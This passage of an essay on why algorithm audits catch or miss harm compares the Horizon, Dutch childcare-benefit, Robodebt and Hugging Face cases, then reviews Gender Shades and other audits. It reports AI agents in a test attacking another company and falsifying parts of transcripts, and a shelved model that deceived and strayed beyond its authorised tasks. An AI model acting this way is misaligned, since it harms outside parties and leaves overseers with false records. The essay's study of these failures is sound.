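OpenAI provided more than 1,000 transcripts of what the agents did and thought, too many for three people to read closely, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

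METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A court may examine some of what METR could not. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

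### The four cases compared

| | Horizon | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | False shortfalls treated as debt or theft | Small mistakes treated as fraud; nationality used in risk scores | Yearly income averaged to create debts | Agents in a test attacked another company |
| Earlier examinations | EY, Second Sight | In-house lawyer, ombudsman | Government lawyers, Ombudsman, tribunal | OpenAI's own testing |
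| Exposed by | Subpostmasters, journalists, a civil court | Parents' lawyer, journalists, members of parliament | Recipients, journalists, legal aid lawyers | OpenAI |
| Harm began | 1999 | 2014, for the families the ombudsman studied | 2015 | 11 July 2026 |
| First prominent public warning | 2009 | 2017 | 2016 | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Court ruling or main report | 2019 | 2020 | 2019 | 26 August 2026 |
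| Links that failed | Scope, reporting, action | Action | Evidence, reporting, action | Scope or evidence; not established |

In the three government cases, at least half of the delay came after the problem was public: ten of 20 years for Horizon, three of six for the Dutch families and three of four for Robodebt. Better detection could have shortened only the delay before that point. The people harmed, or their lawyers, did much of the detecting. Similarly, tips expose more workplace fraud than external auditors do.

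These cases also show why a technical audit can be accurate and still miss the harm. Robodebt's arithmetic was right and EY's findings on access were sound. In the Dutch case, most of the damage came from a repayment rule outside the model. To find the harm, an auditor would have had to ask what happened to a person after the software produced a number.

### Failures that never became scandals

The main objection to this evidence is that it contains only failures that earlier checks did not stop. Suppose 100 dangerous errors would each cause a scandal if released. Whether auditors stop 90 of them or only 10, the scandals will come only from the errors they missed. A list of scandals, however long, therefore can't provide a detection rate.

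The way cases come to light may also exaggerate how often warnings are ignored. An ignored warning leaves a memo that a journalist or inquiry can find years later, while an error nobody looked for leaves no memo and makes a duller story. A failure can also become a scandal only if someone notices it. Subpostmasters accused of theft knew they had not stolen anything, but patients whom hospital software ranked too low for extra help had no way to know that a healthier person had taken their place. Researchers discovered this from medical records.

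Cases where a check prevents harm are harder to find because companies rarely announce products they decide not to release. One exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October but shelved, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

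All five links held for GPT-6.1 Astra because of OpenAI's own staff. No outside audit led to the decision not to release the model. The staff could examine it before release and report directly to people who could stop it, though those people could also have chosen to release it anyway. Nobody can say how much harm the decision prevented, because the public never used the model. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

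Amsterdam built a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, found in testing that it was biased against people without Dutch nationality, and retrained it. The retraining seemed to fix the problem, but when the city tried the new version on real applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others and did no better than caseworkers. Amsterdam abandoned the project in 2023, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

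These two cases can't provide a detection rate either, but they show that tests can stop a release when the people running them are willing to accept a bad result. To measure how often tests stop a release, researchers would need a record of every test and the decision that followed, including releases that went ahead.

### Error rates after a public audit

The best before-and-after evidence on the last link comes from software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (Face++) on photographs of members of parliament. The products were wrong for 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*. For lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's product made no errors and IBM's was wrong for 0.3%.

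The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017, without naming anyone, and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after getting the results, and the other two companies took about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added two companies.

| Company | Named in first audit | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Error, all faces, 2017 | Same, 2018 |
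|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

All three named companies improved most for the group their products had served worst. Comparing them with Kairos and Amazon is weak evidence that the audit caused this, because nobody had tested those two in 2017. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women could have fallen from, say, 50% to 31%, a larger drop than IBM's. But being named probably made a difference, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, and Amazon in 2018 was still performing about as badly as IBM had before the audit.

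The design of the audit probably helped. It named three competitors at once, which gave each a reason not to be the last to improve. The researchers also gave the companies time to respond before publication and used a test that others could repeat. Repeating it was important because IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the rate in the outside version was 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

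Companies sharply reduced the error that the audit found, but may have done little about a more harmful one. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A false match can lead police to the wrong person, which is usually much worse than a wrong guess about someone's gender.

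### Which audits lead to action

Few algorithm audits have a follow-up like this. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some audits led to changes in the audited system, company policy or the law.

Journalists' audits had the most impact. For example, reporting by The Markup helped end the use of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaign groups and some lawyers also achieved a lot, often through legal action. The law firm Foxglove helped to overturn the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had used to set school-leaving grades, and to halt one that the UK government used to sort visa applications. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won a court order that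 stopped algorithmic cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities.

Academic audits seldom came with demands for specific changes, and the results of consultancies' audits were mostly unclear. After the consultancy ORCAA audited its hiring assessments, HireVue said it would change its practices and stop analysing applicants' faces, but only once a privacy group had complained to a federal regulator.

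These findings don't show that a journalist's audit is more likely to succeed than a consultant's. Birhane and colleagues chose two of the most prominent news outlets to represent journalism, and did not calculate a success rate for any group. They also counted media coverage as impact, which journalists produce by definition. Consultancies often keep their work confidential, so a client might fix a serious error without any outsider learning about it. Researchers face the same difficulty with corrections made to company accounts before publication.

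The academic sample is also incomplete, since it came from computing conferences and left out general science journals such as *Science*, where Obermeyer and colleagues published their study of the hospital software. That study led the manufacturer to work on a less biased version, so academic audits may have done somewhat better than the review suggests.

In the successful audits, the auditors tended to name a particular system, describe a specific harm and ask someone in particular to act on it. It seemed to matter less whether they worked for the company, or whether the audit came before or after release. Birhane and colleagues class anyone under contract to the company as an internal auditor, including the firms that examine online platforms under EU law. Internal auditors may get better access, but they can struggle to persuade managers to act and may not be free to publish their findings.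 Outside auditors can publish, but companies can ignore them or retaliate.

Many of the successful cases also involved a court or regulator that could order a change. Foxglove and the American Civil Liberties Union could not switch off an algorithm themselves, and the Dutch ombudsman could not cancel a family's debt. Someone who finds a low impact ratio under New York's weakly enforced law on hiring tools cannot order a change either.
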